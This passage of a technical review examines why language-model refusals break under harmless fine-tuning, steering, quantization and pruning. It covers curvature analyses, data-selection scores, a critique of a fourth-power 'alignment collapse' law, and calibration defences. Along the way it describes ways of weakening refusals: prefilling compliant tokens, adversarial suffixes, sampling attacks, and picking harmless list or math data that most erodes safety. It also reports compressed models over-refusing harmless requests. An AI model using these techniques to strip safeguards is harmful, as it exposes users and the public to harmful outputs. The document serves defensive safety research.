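It is hard to say how much the curvature contributed, though. Bach and colleagues estimated H from about ten pairs of weight changes and gradient changes, so they could distinguish only a few directions from the rest, and some of those pairs came from harmful examples. They compared their method with plain gradient steps by plotting both paths, but did not report how many harmful answers the plain steps would have left. Their estimate of H also covers only the LoRA weights.

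The restored refusals were easy to get around. When Bach and colleagues started the Llama 3.1 model's answers with the first four tokens of a compliant reply, the repaired model answered harmfully 63.0 percent of the time, compared with 78.4 percent for the fine-tuned model and 47.4 percent for the original. This mirrors the effect of starting an answer with an apology and suggests that much of the safety in all three versions depends on the first few words.

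### Stiff directions inside the model's signals

In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Seyedarmin Azizi and colleagues measured curvature with respect to a steering vector, not the weights. Removing the high-curvature part of the steering vector raised refusal rates. Across three models and four behaviors, the largest eigenvalue they estimated was 50 to 3,727 times the smallest. The 15 sharpest directions held only 1 to 5 percent of the steering vector's squared length.

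For refusals, they defined the loss by the probability that the answer begins with "I", as in "I can't help with that". Steering a Llama model only along the sharpest directions moved this probability the wrong way on every request they tested. But when they used these directions to try to make models comply, the Llama model refused every request and the Qwen model fully complied only 2 percent of the time. Steering with the rest of the steering vector worked much better.

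In this setting, changes along the stiffest directions mostly disrupted the model and did little to turn refusal into useful compliance. It is unclear whether the same is true of weights, since many different weight changes can produce the same change in a signal, and a weight change affects every later layer.

### The missing comparison

None of these studies compares the directions that matter for safety with the curvature spectrum of the same model's average loss. Guo and colleagues compare refusals only with science questions, and they report how concentrated each spectrum is but not whether the two share directions. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) finds a similarly concentrated Fisher information matrix for safety, using 100 safe completions, but does not report a matching spectrum for ordinary text. Granziol and Juarev measured the spectrum of OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter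 model on ordinary text but used no safety data. Merullo and colleagues related average curvature to memorization, facts and reasoning but not to refusals.

The mixture formula allows a direction to be stiff for refusals and sloppy for the average loss, but only measurement can show whether the important safety directions have both properties. Measuring this seems feasible because it doesn't require the full Hessian. Researchers could take a model's stiffest safety directions, multiply each by the Hessian of the model's loss on ordinary text, and compare the resulting curvature with the curvature along random directions and along the stiffest directions for ordinary text. Nadaf made part of this comparison for the directions behind emergent misalignment.

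Saturation would make safety directions harder to choose, because curvature measured on confident refusals could miss the most dangerous directions. One way around this is to measure curvature on requests that the model refuses about half the time, where p(1 − p) is largest. Another is to measure how quickly the refusal logit changes as the weights move, then move the weights a realistic distance and count the refusals.

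## Why does harmless fine-tuning reach the directions that matter for safety?

Harmless fine-tuning reaches the directions that matter for safety at least partly because some harmless examples push the weights the same way harmful ones do. A random update would barely move the weights along a small set of sensitive directions, so the training data must be steering them that way. Researchers have also proposed that the path of the weights may bend toward sensitive directions as training continues, and that a model may drift back toward the behavior it learned before safety training. There is some evidence for both, but the main mathematical argument for the bending path fails on a simple example.

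### Harmless examples that favor compliance

He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, searched Alpaca and Dolly for the harmless examples that do the most damage. Their method relies on the first-order effect of a single training step. If a model takes a gradient step of size η on an example z, its loss on another example z′ falls by about

η × ∇L(z) · ∇L(z′).

So if the two gradients point in similar directions, training on a shopping list could make a harmful answer more likely.

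They took ten requests about illegal activities and paired each one with both a harmful answer and a refusal. Let g_harm and g_safe be the average gradients for the two sets of answers. After filtering out harmful content and refusals, they scored every remaining example by

score = ∇L(z) · g_harm − ∇L(z) · g_safe.

The loss is a negative log-probability, so g_harm − g_safe is roughly the gradient of the log-odds of refusing. A high score means that a training step on z lowers those log-odds. He et al. made the scores more useful by using only the first ten tokens of each answer. They also rescaled the gradients to equal norm, because short examples otherwise scored highest.

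They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 examples at a time, for about 25 steps, and tested it on 520 harmful requests. The original model answered none of them harmfully. The table gives the average attack success rate over five runs, as judged by GPT-3.5.

| 100 training examples | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 13.0% | 8.2% |
| Highest score | 66.5% | 53.3% |
| Lowest score | 3.8% | 17.5% |
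| Most similar to g_harm alone | 46.6% | 4.9% |
| Least similar to g_harm alone | 53.1% | 47.9% |

The 100 highest-scoring Alpaca examples did as much damage as 100 openly harmful ones, which gave a rate of 65.8 percent. But similarity to harmful gradients alone predicted damage poorly, and in Dolly it ranked the examples backwards. The damage depends on whether a training step favors compliance over refusal. A harmful answer and a refusal to the same request probably share much of their gradient, and subtracting one from the other removes the shared part.

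Many of the damaging examples were lists or mathematics problems. Of the top 100 examples from Alpaca, 45 asked for a list. Fine-tuning on 100 random list examples gave an attack success rate of 39.4 percent, and 100 random mathematics examples gave 56.3 percent. When He and colleagues rewrote the answers in a random set of examples as lists, for instance by putting "1." at the start, the rate rose from 13.0 to 55.5 percent. Since the topics stayed the same, the format must have caused most of the damage. Lists may have this effect because they train the model to open its answers with something other than an apology.

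The same examples, chosen with the gradients of Llama-2-7B-Chat, also made other models less safe. Fine-tuning on them raised the attack success rate of a Llama 3 model to 43.3 percent, compared with 25.9 percent for random examples, and that of a Gemma model to 48.8 percent, compared with 34.2 percent. Part of the danger therefore comes from the data and doesn't depend on one model's exact weights.

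Choosing data by this score could make fine-tuning safer. Fine-tuning on the 100 lowest-scoring problems from GSM8K gave a rate of 19.4 percent, compared with 41.0 percent for random ones. Math accuracy was 19.2 percent with the low-scoring problems and 21.0 percent with the random ones, but with 500 test questions, a difference that small could be chance.

Direct overlap between harmless and harmful gradients only partly explains the damage. Random examples had a slightly negative average similarity to the harmful gradient, about −0.04, so the first steps should have made harmful answers less likely, but the attack success rate rose. Lists had a similarity of 0.05 and GSM8K problems 0.01, yet random samples of each did about the same damage. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning also weakened refusals when it used only the harmless examples whose gradients least resembled harmful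 ones. The first-order formula describes one small step from the starting weights, and the gradients change once the weights have moved.

### Can a small edit stay local?

Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, in *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, prove that overlap can make side effects unavoidable, even when the weights barely move. Their theorem covers models trained on a few examples with a squared-error loss. In this setting, the weight change Δ lies almost entirely in the span of the gradients of the model's outputs on those examples. On other inputs, the outputs change by an average squared amount of about

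ΔᵀKΔ,

where K is the average of JᵀJ over those inputs and J holds the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. For a squared-error loss with unit noise, K is the Fisher information matrix. If the other inputs are harmful requests, it is a safety Fisher.

Suppose every direction in the span has curvature of at least c under K. A weight change of length D then alters the other outputs by at least cD² on average. D cannot be arbitrarily small, because the weights have to move some minimum distance to fit the new examples. A penalty on distance doesn't help if the model still fits the examples, because the movement required to fit them causes the side effects.

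The guarantee depends on the least sensitive direction in the span, so a single direction with no effect on refusals reduces it to zero. Larger fine-tuning datasets span more directions, so they are more likely to include one like this. The theorem also establishes only that outputs change, not that they become harmful. Awasthi and colleagues tested it on linear and simple nonlinear models rather than language models.

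### A path that bends

In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Max Springer and colleagues at Princeton argue that even if fine-tuning initially has no overlap with the directions that matter for safety, the curvature of the fine-tuning loss can still steer the weights into them.

Let F be the safety Fisher at the starting weights, and let P be the projection onto its stiffest directions. Let g and H be the gradient and Hessian of the fine-tuning loss at the same point. The argument requires three conditions, which the paper calls the Alignment Instability Condition:

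1. Safety has a few stiff directions, and all the other eigenvalues of F add up to almost nothing.
2. The fine-tuning gradient is almost perpendicular to the stiff directions, so ‖Pg‖ is at most some small number ε.
3. The vector Hg, which describes how the gradient turns as training proceeds, has a substantial component in the stiff directions. Formally, ‖F^½PHg‖ is at least γ.

Treat training as a smooth flow in which the weights move at velocity −g. Differentiating the velocity gives an acceleration of Hg, because the gradient changes as the weights move. To second order, the path after training time t is

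θ(t) − θ(0) ≈ −t g + ½t² Hg.

Now project this onto the stiff directions. The term −t g almost disappears because of condition 2, which leaves a sideways motion of ½t² PHg. The quadratic formula squares the motion, so

safety loss ≈ ½ ‖F^½P(½t² Hg)‖² ≥ γ²t⁴/8.

Doubling the training time would therefore multiply the safety loss by sixteen. (The paper's own version has an extra factor for the curvature of the stiff directions, but γ already includes it.)

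Springer and colleagues present this as an explanation for sudden safety failures. A loss that grows as t⁴ stays flat for longer and then climbs more steeply than one that grows as t². But the loss grows purely as t⁴ only if the initial overlap is almost exactly zero. Any remaining overlap, or any small curvature left in the sloppy directions, adds a t² term that is larger than the t⁴ term early in training.

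### The error term is too large

The quadratic formula is an approximation, so the proof has to show that its error is too small to matter. The paper bounds the error by a constant times the cube of the total distance moved. That distance includes motion along the sloppy directions, which grows in proportion to t, so the error can be of order t³. At small t, this is larger than the predicted safety loss, which is of order t⁴. If both constants were 1, then at t = 0.1 the predicted loss would be 0.0001 and the possible error 0.001. The resulting lower bound on the loss is negative, so it doesn't show that any safety is lost.

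The appendices don't close this gap. The proof of the fourth-power law includes the t³ error, then drops it in the next step. A second appendix allows the stiff directions to rotate during training, but its proof drops the same error. A third replaces the assumption that the original model is perfectly safe with a weaker one, but still subtracts a cubic term.

A simple example shows that the gap is real. Take a model with two weights, x and y, and the safety loss

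½(y − x²)².

At the origin, this loss has a curvature of 1 along y and 0 along x, so y is stiff and x is flat. The safety loss is zero along the parabola y = x², which is the bottom of the valley. The table compares two paths that start at the origin and initially head along x.

| Path | Sideways motion | Loss by quadratic formula | True loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bending, (t, t²) | t² | t⁴/2 | 0 |
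| Straight, (t, 0) | 0 | 0 | t⁴/2 |

The quadratic formula is wrong in both cases. The bending path moves in the stiff direction without raising the safety loss because it follows the valley floor. On the straight path, the safety loss grows as t⁴ even though the path never moves in the stiff direction, because the valley curves away from it.

Training can follow the bending path. If the fine-tuning loss is −x·e^(2y), gradient flow from the origin moves exactly along the parabola. All three conditions hold, with ε = 0 and γ = 2, so the law predicts a safety loss of at least t⁴/2, but the true loss stays at zero. The example also meets the paper's other assumptions, because ½(y − x²)² is the Kullback–Leibler divergence for a model whose output is normally distributed with mean y − x² and variance 1.

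The appendix on rotating directions adds the condition that the bending must outweigh the rotation, which this example violates. A corrected law might be provable using a condition like this. For a path (t, bt²), the true loss is ½(b − 1)²t⁴, so it grows as the fourth power of t unless b = 1. This growth depends on the difference between the bend in the path and the bend in the valley, not on the path alone. The argument therefore describes a way harmless training could damage safety, but it does not show that the damage is "structurally inevitable", as the paper claims.

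In June 2026, four of the same researchers published a more cautious version. Turbal, Metevier and colleagues (2026) call the three conditions "sufficient" for degradation and say that curvature "can" cause drift, but they still claim to prove fourth-power growth. (The paper index papers.cool lists their abstract under the title *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion*, which seems to belong to a different paper.)

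### What the experiments measured

Springer and colleagues tested parts of the theory on two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama 3.2 3B. They estimated a safety Fisher matrix for each weight matrix from 100 safe completions, after compressing every gradient to 4,096 numbers. The eigenvalues fell off sharply in every type of weight matrix, as condition 1 requires. However, a Fisher matrix built from so few examples would look concentrated for any task, a limitation that also applies to Guo and colleagues' measurements.

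They then fine-tuned both models on seven datasets. A judge model rated the harmfulness of the answers from 1 to 5.

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen, full | Qwen, LoRA | Llama, full | Llama, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, random 100 | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| GSM8K, random 100 | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
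| Alpaca, 100 chosen by He and colleagues' method | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Openly harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

The paper states that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness, but two of the LoRA runs barely changed the Llama model's score. Kim and colleagues also argue that fine-tuning on harmless data doesn't inevitably damage safety, since they traced much of the damage to poor training settings.

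To connect the damage to geometry, Springer and colleagues computed an overlap score for each finished model,

overlap score = zᵀFz,

where z is the compressed weight change and F the compressed safety Fisher. This is twice the safety loss that the quadratic formula predicts. Under full fine-tuning, the financial and medical advice had scores similar to those of the openly harmful data, while the summaries, the random Alpaca examples and the mathematics problems had much lower ones.

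This supports the theory less than it appears to. The financial and medical advice is bad advice, so it isn't surprising that its updates resemble harmful ones. The selected Alpaca examples are the most informative test, because they are harmless but damaged both models badly under full fine-tuning. The overlap score did not clearly separate them from the benign datasets. Springer and colleagues suggest that the compression added noise or that Alpaca is too varied. Mathematics is also a problem for the theory, because it had a low overlap score but raised the Qwen model's harmfulness from 1.24 to 3.42.

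Under LoRA, the score did not clearly track harmfulness. Springer and colleagues suggest that LoRA may introduce new dominant directions that the original Fisher matrix does not capture, or that the bending may be stronger when training restricts the update.

The score also depends on the quadratic formula, which can be inaccurate for real updates. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) compared the formula's predictions with the actual loss on pretraining data after fine-tuning on code. The formula usually predicted too large a loss, and the error grew with the fine-tuning learning rate. For confident refusals, saturation can make the formula predict too small a loss.

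None of these experiments measures the fourth-power law, which would require tracking the safety loss during training. Springer and colleagues report scores only for finished models. They also did not measure how close the fine-tuning gradients were to perpendicular at the start, or how strongly the training path bent. A high overlap score could therefore come from direct overlap, of the kind He and colleagues found, without any bending.

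Observing fourth-power growth would not show that the path bends either, since the straight path in the two-weight example also produces it. Measuring the bending directly would be more informative. Springer and colleagues call the necessary curvature computation prohibitive, but testing the argument requires only the product Hg, not the full Hessian.

### Drifting back toward pretraining

Safety training uses far less data than pretraining. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang et al., 2024) argues that this imbalance makes a model "elastic", meaning that further training tends to return it to its earlier behavior.

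Ji and colleagues' theorem treats a language model as a program for compressing text, since a model that predicts text well can also encode it in fewer bits. The model compresses a large pretraining dataset, a small alignment dataset and an even smaller new dataset. As the new dataset grows, compression of the alignment data worsens faster than compression of the pretraining data, by a factor roughly proportional to the ratio of their sizes. If the pretraining dataset were 10,000 times larger than the alignment dataset, compression of the alignment data would worsen on the order of 10,000 times as much. Ji and colleagues compare the two datasets to springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring, the alignment data, more than the stronger one.

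The theorem assumes that the model learns all three datasets together, whereas in fine-tuning it usually learns the new data last and on its own. The theorem also assumes that the probabilities of different texts follow a Pareto distribution, which Ji and colleagues name as its main theoretical limitation. Because the result depends on dataset sizes, it cannot explain why 100 answers written as lists do more damage than the same 100 answers in their original form.

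In the first of two tests of this idea, Ji and colleagues saved three successive versions of a model during fine-tuning and had each one answer new prompts. They then trained later versions on the answers of earlier ones, and vice versa. In all 27 comparisons, across three Llama models and three datasets, the training loss was lower when a later version was trained on an earlier version's answers, though some gaps were tiny, such as 0.1719 compared with 0.1721. The two runs also used different answers, so part of the difference could arise because the earlier versions wrote more predictable text.

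In the other test, they trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe examples and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe examples lost their safety behavior faster and ended up less safe. Safety also dropped more steeply at first in larger models and in models with more pretraining. But unsafe examples directly push a model toward harmful answers, so this experiment doesn't show that harmless data would do the same. Guo and colleagues found the reverse with harmless data. Their Llama model trained on 10,000 safety examples stayed safer than the one trained on 256.

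*A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion* (2026) tests harmless fine-tuning more directly. It uses a model's training history to define a direction in the model's internal signals that points back toward earlier behavior. During fine-tuning, the signals soon drifted toward this direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.43 after the first update and 0.65 after twenty. Blocking movement along the direction cut harmfulness from 19.0 to 8.5 percent, with little loss of performance on the new task.

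The blocking experiment is good evidence that drift toward earlier behavior causes some of the damage. The similarity figures are weaker evidence because the paper compares them with random directions, and almost any systematic change in a model's signals would stand out from those. The paper also studies a direction in the model's signals rather than in its weights, so the result doesn't identify which weight directions are responsible.

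### Erasing a behavior without opposing it

*A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility* (ICML 2026) links this kind of reversal to curvature in Pythia-70M, a very small language model. The researchers fine-tuned the model on narrow data mixed with varying amounts of pretraining data, then trained it on pretraining data alone. They call the share of narrow data in the mix its concentration.

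At each step of the later training, they split the change in the loss on the narrow data into two parts. For a plain gradient step of size η, with gradient g_pre on the pretraining data, the change is about

−η g_narrow · g_pre + ½η² g_preᵀ H_narrow g_pre.

The first term is harmful when the two gradients oppose each other, but the second can be harmful even when they don't. For example, if the gradients were perpendicular, a step of length 0.1 along a direction with curvature 50 would raise the loss on the narrow data by 0.25.

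The curvature term mattered more as the concentration rose. The loss on the narrow data also became steadily sharper along the direction in which later training moved the weights. Ordinary training could therefore more easily undo what the model had learned when the fine-tuning was more concentrated.

This mechanism is simpler than the one Springer and colleagues propose, in which the curvature of the new task's loss bends the path. In the Pythia study, even a straight step does damage, because the loss on the behavior the model is losing is curved. The same mechanism may apply to refusals, because a model that refuses confidently has almost no gradient on them. A new task's gradient then has little to oppose, so a check for conflicting gradients could miss the danger. But the study did not test refusals, and the Pythia model is about a hundredth the size of the chat models in most safety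 experiments.

If concentration makes a behavior fragile, mixing pretraining data into safety training might make refusals last longer but slow learning. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026) reports such a trade-off for fine-tuning in general, where an intermediate share of pretraining data best balanced learning the new task with retaining old abilities. The paper bases this finding on measurements of how sharply one loss curves along the update direction of another. Taking the same measurement with refusals as the first loss and a harmless task as the second would show whether harmless updates move the weights along directions that are stiff for safety.

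## Does compression that preserves average loss preserve safety?

Compression that barely changes average loss can still change how often a model refuses. Mild compression usually does little harm, but some 4-bit models refuse much less often while still scoring well on ordinary text. A few models refuse more often. Heavier compression tends to damage both refusals and general ability. Compression is a useful test of whether safety lies in flat directions because most methods discard whatever has little effect on ordinary text.

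### How compression chooses what to discard

Developers compress models to run them on cheaper hardware. Pruning sets some of the weights to zero, and the fraction set to zero is called the sparsity. Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits by rounding it to one of a limited set of values, such as the sixteen values that four bits allow.

Le Cun, Denker and Solla introduced a pruning method called optimal brain damage in 1990. Removing a weight wᵢ moves it by −wᵢ, so the quadratic formula gives the expected rise in loss as

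score = ½ Hᵢᵢ wᵢ²,

or half the curvature times the squared weight. The method removes the weights with the lowest scores, so a large weight can go if the loss is flat along it. The score uses only the diagonal of the Hessian, which means it ignores how changes to different weights interact. A later method, optimal brain surgeon, takes these interactions into account and adjusts the remaining weights to compensate (*Second order derivatives for network pruning* explains the reasoning).

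The full Hessian of a language model is too large for this, so newer methods compress one layer at a time. Instead of the model's loss, they use the reconstruction error

‖WX − ŴX‖²,

where W holds the layer's original weights, Ŵ the compressed ones, and X the layer's incoming signals on a sample of ordinary text, the calibration text. The Hessian of this error is proportional to XXᵀ, which is small enough to compute. SparseGPT, a pruning method, inverts this matrix to work out how the surviving weights should change, as *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning* (2026) explains. GPTQ does something similar for quantization.

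*A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (2023) introduces Wanda, which scores each weight by multiplying its magnitude by the norm of its input activations. Wanda removes the weights with the lowest scores and leaves the rest unchanged. The square of a weight's score is the error in the layer's output from removing that weight alone, so Wanda is a form of optimal brain damage that uses this error in place of the model's loss.

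Calibration samples are small. *Beyond Perplexity* (Xu, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) used 128 texts for SparseGPT, Wanda, GPTQ and AWQ, a quantization method that protects the weights with the strongest incoming signals. A sample this small may contain no refusals. Reconstruction error also measures only the size of an output change, so a change that would turn a refusal into an answer counts the same as an equally large change that would have no effect.

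### Two weights with the same score

In this invented example, optimal brain damage gives two weights the same score on ordinary text:

| | Weight P | Weight Q |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| Curvature on ordinary text | 0.02 | 2 |
| Score on ordinary text | 0.0009 | 0.0009 |
| Curvature on refusals | 50 | 2 |
| Rise in refusal loss if removed | 2.25 | 0.0009 |

Removing P would eliminate most refusals, while removing Q would have almost no effect. If refusals made up a tenth of the calibration text, P's score would rise to about 0.23, roughly 250 times Q's, and the method would keep P.

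Rounding a weight like P does much less damage than removing it. If the available values were 0.04 apart, rounding would move P by at most 0.02 and add at most 0.01 to the refusal loss. This helps explain why quantization usually does less harm than pruning, although quantization moves nearly every weight at once and the small effects can add up.

### Bit width is a poor guide

Hong, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding Compressed Trust*, tested five compression methods on three language models, using eight measures of trustworthiness such as ethics and fairness. Quantizing the models to 4 bits preserved their trustworthiness, but quantizing to 3 bits or pruning half the weights reduced it significantly. The researchers warned that ordinary benchmarks do not reveal this damage.

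More recent tests show that models with the same number of bits can behave very differently. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) compressed six models with up to seven billion parameters. The first six formats in the table are commonly used to run models on personal computers. The last column gives the largest change in any model's refusal rate, as scored by a model judge.

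| Format | Approximate bits | Models | Largest change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 8 | 4 | 2.6 |
| Q6_K | 6 | 6 | 1.8 |
| Q5_K_M | 5 | 6 | 2.7 |
| Q4_K_M | 4 | 6 | 2.7 |
| Q3_K_S | 3 | 6 | 8.2 |
| Q2_K | 2 | 6 | 16.4 |
| AWQ | 4 | 5 | 56.8 |
| GPTQ | 4 | 6 | 51.4 |

In seven of the eleven AWQ and GPTQ models, refusal rates fell by at least 10 points while answer quality scores fell by less than 2 points or improved. For example, GPTQ left the quality score of Llama 3.2 3B unchanged but lowered its refusal rate by 20.9 points. Both methods also damaged a small Qwen model, but its quality collapsed too, so an ordinary quality check would have caught the problem.

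The quality measure, BERTScore, compares an answer with a reference text and does not measure average loss. It rose by 8.5 points when GPTQ compressed Llama 3.2 1B, while the model's refusals fell by 68.2 points on the paper's main measure. Compression is unlikely to have improved the model that much. Kadadekar's results are therefore stronger evidence against relying on quality scores like BERTScore than against relying on perplexity.

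*Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also found that AWQ weakened refusals more than general ability, but its main comparison exaggerates the effect. It compares an ASR of 42.4 percent for a 4-bit Llama 2 model with 0.3 percent for the original. The 42.4 percent was measured under an attack that changes how the model samples its words, and the original's ASR under that attack was already 25.1 percent. Under the same attack, then, AWQ raised the ASR by 17 points, while the model's MT-Bench score for helpfulness fell only from 6.65 to 6.51.

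The same attack succeeded 39.1 percent of the time on an 8-bit version, which makes this study an exception to the usual finding that 8 bits are safe. The attack may expose weaknesses that ordinary requests do not.

### Refusals can change before the loss does

*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) compared refusals with average loss more directly. It tested 4-bit versions of three chat models with three to four billion parameters, and measured loss on the original models' own replies to 200 harmless prompts.

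The 4-bit version of Llama 3.2 3B complied with 34.8 percent of 400 jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a model into answering harmful requests. The original complied with 45.0 percent. But the 4-bit version's refusal rate on harmless requests written in the same style also rose by 5.7 percentage points, so it had not become better at recognizing harm. Qwen2.5-3B became more compliant when Kaya started its replies with a few compliant words. The 4-bit version went on to give harmful content 24.2 percent of the time, up from 18.0 percent for the original. The third model showed no significant change, and neither did any of the 8-bit versions.

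Kaya then applied only half of the rounding error to the Llama model. Loss rose by 0.005 per token, which a routine perplexity check would probably miss, but the model's compliance with jailbreak prompts fell by 5.8 percentage points. With the full error, loss had risen by 0.038, more than seven times as much, but compliance had changed by less than twice as much.

The theory of curvature may explain this. The original model wrote the test replies, so its weights are probably close to a minimum of the loss on them, where the loss grows as the square of the distance moved or a higher power. There is no reason to expect the refusal rate to be at a minimum or maximum there, so it can change in proportion to the distance. For small enough movements, it then changes faster than the loss. In Kaya's experiments, the refusal rate changed almost linearly with the size of the error, and reversing the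 error seemed to reverse the effect.

Random errors of the same size had an average effect close to zero, and Kaya concludes that the shifts depend on the specific rounding error. But six random errors changed the Llama model's compliance by between −7.3 and +6.5 points, with a standard deviation of about 5 points. Rounding changed it by −10.3 points, which is less than two standard deviations from their average. That could be an unusually large example of what any error of that size might do, so it doesn't show that rounding is especially dangerous.

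Perplexity can also miss the loss of safety training because a base model can have lower perplexity than its safety-trained version. In *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025) measured a perplexity of 6.14 on Wikipedia text for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and 7.23 for the safety-trained version. A compressed model that partly reverted to its base version could therefore score better on this test.

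### Severe compression breaks more than refusals

When compression is severe, refusals may change only because the model no longer works. Wee and colleagues used GPTQ to quantize both the weights and the activations of Llama 3.1 8B to 4 bits, which is much harsher than quantizing the weights alone. Perplexity rose from 7.23 to 60.8, and average accuracy on eleven ordinary tasks fell from 68.0 to 36.5 percent. Its score on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice safety test, fell from 62.6 to 36.6 percent, but a model this badly damaged would do poorly on almost any test.

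A broken model can also look safer. When Xu and colleagues heavily pruned a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model by removing its smallest weights, its toxicity score dropped almost to zero because the output was no longer language. They measured toxicity and bias rather than refusals, but a judge that checks only for harmful content would also rate such output as safe.

*Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports these outcomes separately for a model that handles images and text. The table shows how the model responded to harmful requests after pruning with Wanda.

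| Sparsity | Coherent refusal | Incoherent output | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 37.0% | 1.4% | 61.6% |
| 20% | 35.6% | 2.1% | 62.3% |
| 30% | 31.7% | 3.8% | 64.4% |
| 50% | 22.0% | 22.0% | 56.1% |

Up to 30 percent sparsity, about half of the lost refusals became harmful answers. Between 30 and 50 percent, refusals fell by another 10 points and harmful answers fell by 8, with incoherent output replacing both. A test that reported only refusals would have made the second drop look like a larger loss of safety. A 4-bit version of the same model still refused 33.9 percent of the requests and gave incoherent output for only 1.9 percent.

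### Pruning that makes a model refuse more

Light pruning sometimes improves safety. In *Pruning for Protection*, Hasan, Rugina and Wang (2024) used Wanda to prune only the attention layers, which combine information from different positions in the text. They tested three chat models on 225 harmful tasks, each placed in ten jailbreak prompts.

Pruning 20 percent of the attention weights in Llama 2 7B raised its refusal rate by an average of 8.5 percent across five kinds of harm. General ability fell only slightly, with perplexity rising from 6.94 to 7.16 and the MMLU score falling from 48.3 to 47.5 percent. Hasan and colleagues counted irrelevant and inadequate answers as successful attacks, so incoherent output does not explain the improvement. But pruning 30 percent made the model less safe than the original, and a Mistral model that had little resistance to attacks before pruning did not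 improve at any pruning level.

This compression was very mild. Attention layers hold about a third of this Llama model's weights, so pruning 20 percent of those weights removes only about 6 percent of the model. Hasan and colleagues suggest that pruning makes the model less easily distracted by the jailbreak text. The jailbreaks may also depend on exact weights, which would fit Peng and colleagues' finding that slight random noise stopped some jailbreaks from working. As with Kaya's Llama model, an increase in refusals could extend to harmless requests, and general benchmarks like MMLU don't test for such refusals.

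### Does safety data change what counts as negligible?

Adding safety data to the calibration text can preserve refusals that compression would treat as negligible if calibrated on ordinary text alone. *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Chhabra and Khalili, 2025) used Wanda to prune half the weights of two Llama models. It calibrated one version of each model on ordinary Alpaca instructions and another on harmful requests with refusals. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for harmful requests followed by adversarial suffixes, which are strings designed to make the model comply, and the average accuracy over five ordinary tasks.

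| Model | ASR, unpruned | ASR, Alpaca | ASR, safety data | Accuracy, Alpaca | Accuracy, safety data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 9% | 24% | 13% | 61.2% | 59.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 1% | 13% | 4% | 61.7% | 61.4% |

Calibrating on safety data prevented about three-quarters of the damage in both models and had little effect on general accuracy. Since the method and sparsity were the same, the calibration data must have changed which weights the method removed. The test used only 100 harmful requests, from the same collection as the safety data, so the benefit might be smaller for other kinds of harm. The differences were also much smaller without an attack, where the Llama 3 model's ASR was 4 percent after calibration on Alpaca and 1 percent after calibration on safety data.

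By contrast, changing the sample of ordinary text used for calibration hardly affects average loss. In *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, Llama 2 models pruned with five different random samples had nearly identical perplexities, with a standard deviation of about 0.01 for Wanda at 50 percent sparsity. Safety calibration might help SparseGPT even more than Wanda, because SparseGPT also uses the calibration data to adjust the surviving weights.

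Chhabra and Khalili attribute the damage from pruning to a change in the refusal direction, a direction in the model's internal signals that controls whether it refuses, but their own results don't fit this explanation well. In both Llama models, the version calibrated on safety data was safer than the Alpaca version, even though its refusal direction was less similar to the original's. In Kadadekar's quantized models, the refusal direction stayed almost the same even when refusals collapsed.

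The choice of data also matters when developers retrain a compressed model to repair it. *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026) reports that removing whole layers from several small models cut their refusal rates for unsafe requests from 66–97 percent to 29–51 percent. One Qwen model had originally refused 97 percent of unsafe requests and 51 percent of harmless ones. Retraining with safety examples restored this behavior, including its refusals of harmless requests. Retraining without safety examples left it refusing 50 percent of unsafe requests and 6 percent of harmless ones.

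Another approach is to keep the weights that matter most for safety at higher precision. In *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026) score each weight by its average squared gradient on safety data minus a multiple of its average squared gradient on general data, and add a similar score for fairness. They keep the top-scoring weights at 16 bits and report that this reduces the loss of safety from quantization, which was worse in Korean and Arabic than in English.

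Chen and colleagues tested a similar idea on Llama 2. Under the sampling attack, protecting the weights that mattered most for safety lowered the 4-bit model's ASR from 42.4 to 25.0 percent, about the same as the original model's. But the paper's method selects 60 percent of the weights by default. If that applied here, the model would use an average of 11.2 bits per weight instead of 4, and much of the benefit could come from the extra precision alone. Keeping the same number of randomly chosen weights at 16 bits would test this.

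Changing the compression objective can also change what compression preserves, even without safety data. Wee and colleagues calibrated on ordinary Wikipedia text but replaced reconstruction error with an objective that keeps the compressed model's predictions close to those of the safety-trained model and away from those of the base model. A Llama 3.1 model compressed this way scored 60.1 percent on SafetyBench, compared with 57.5 percent for the best standard method they tested, at nearly the same perplexity. The gains for Llama 2 and Qwen2 models were less than one point.

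## Can training make safety robust to weight changes?

Training can help refusals survive harmless fine-tuning and weak attacks, but no method has yet reliably protected them from someone who has the weights and wants to remove them. Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model in the first place seems to work better, though it limits what the model knows rather than making its refusals robust.

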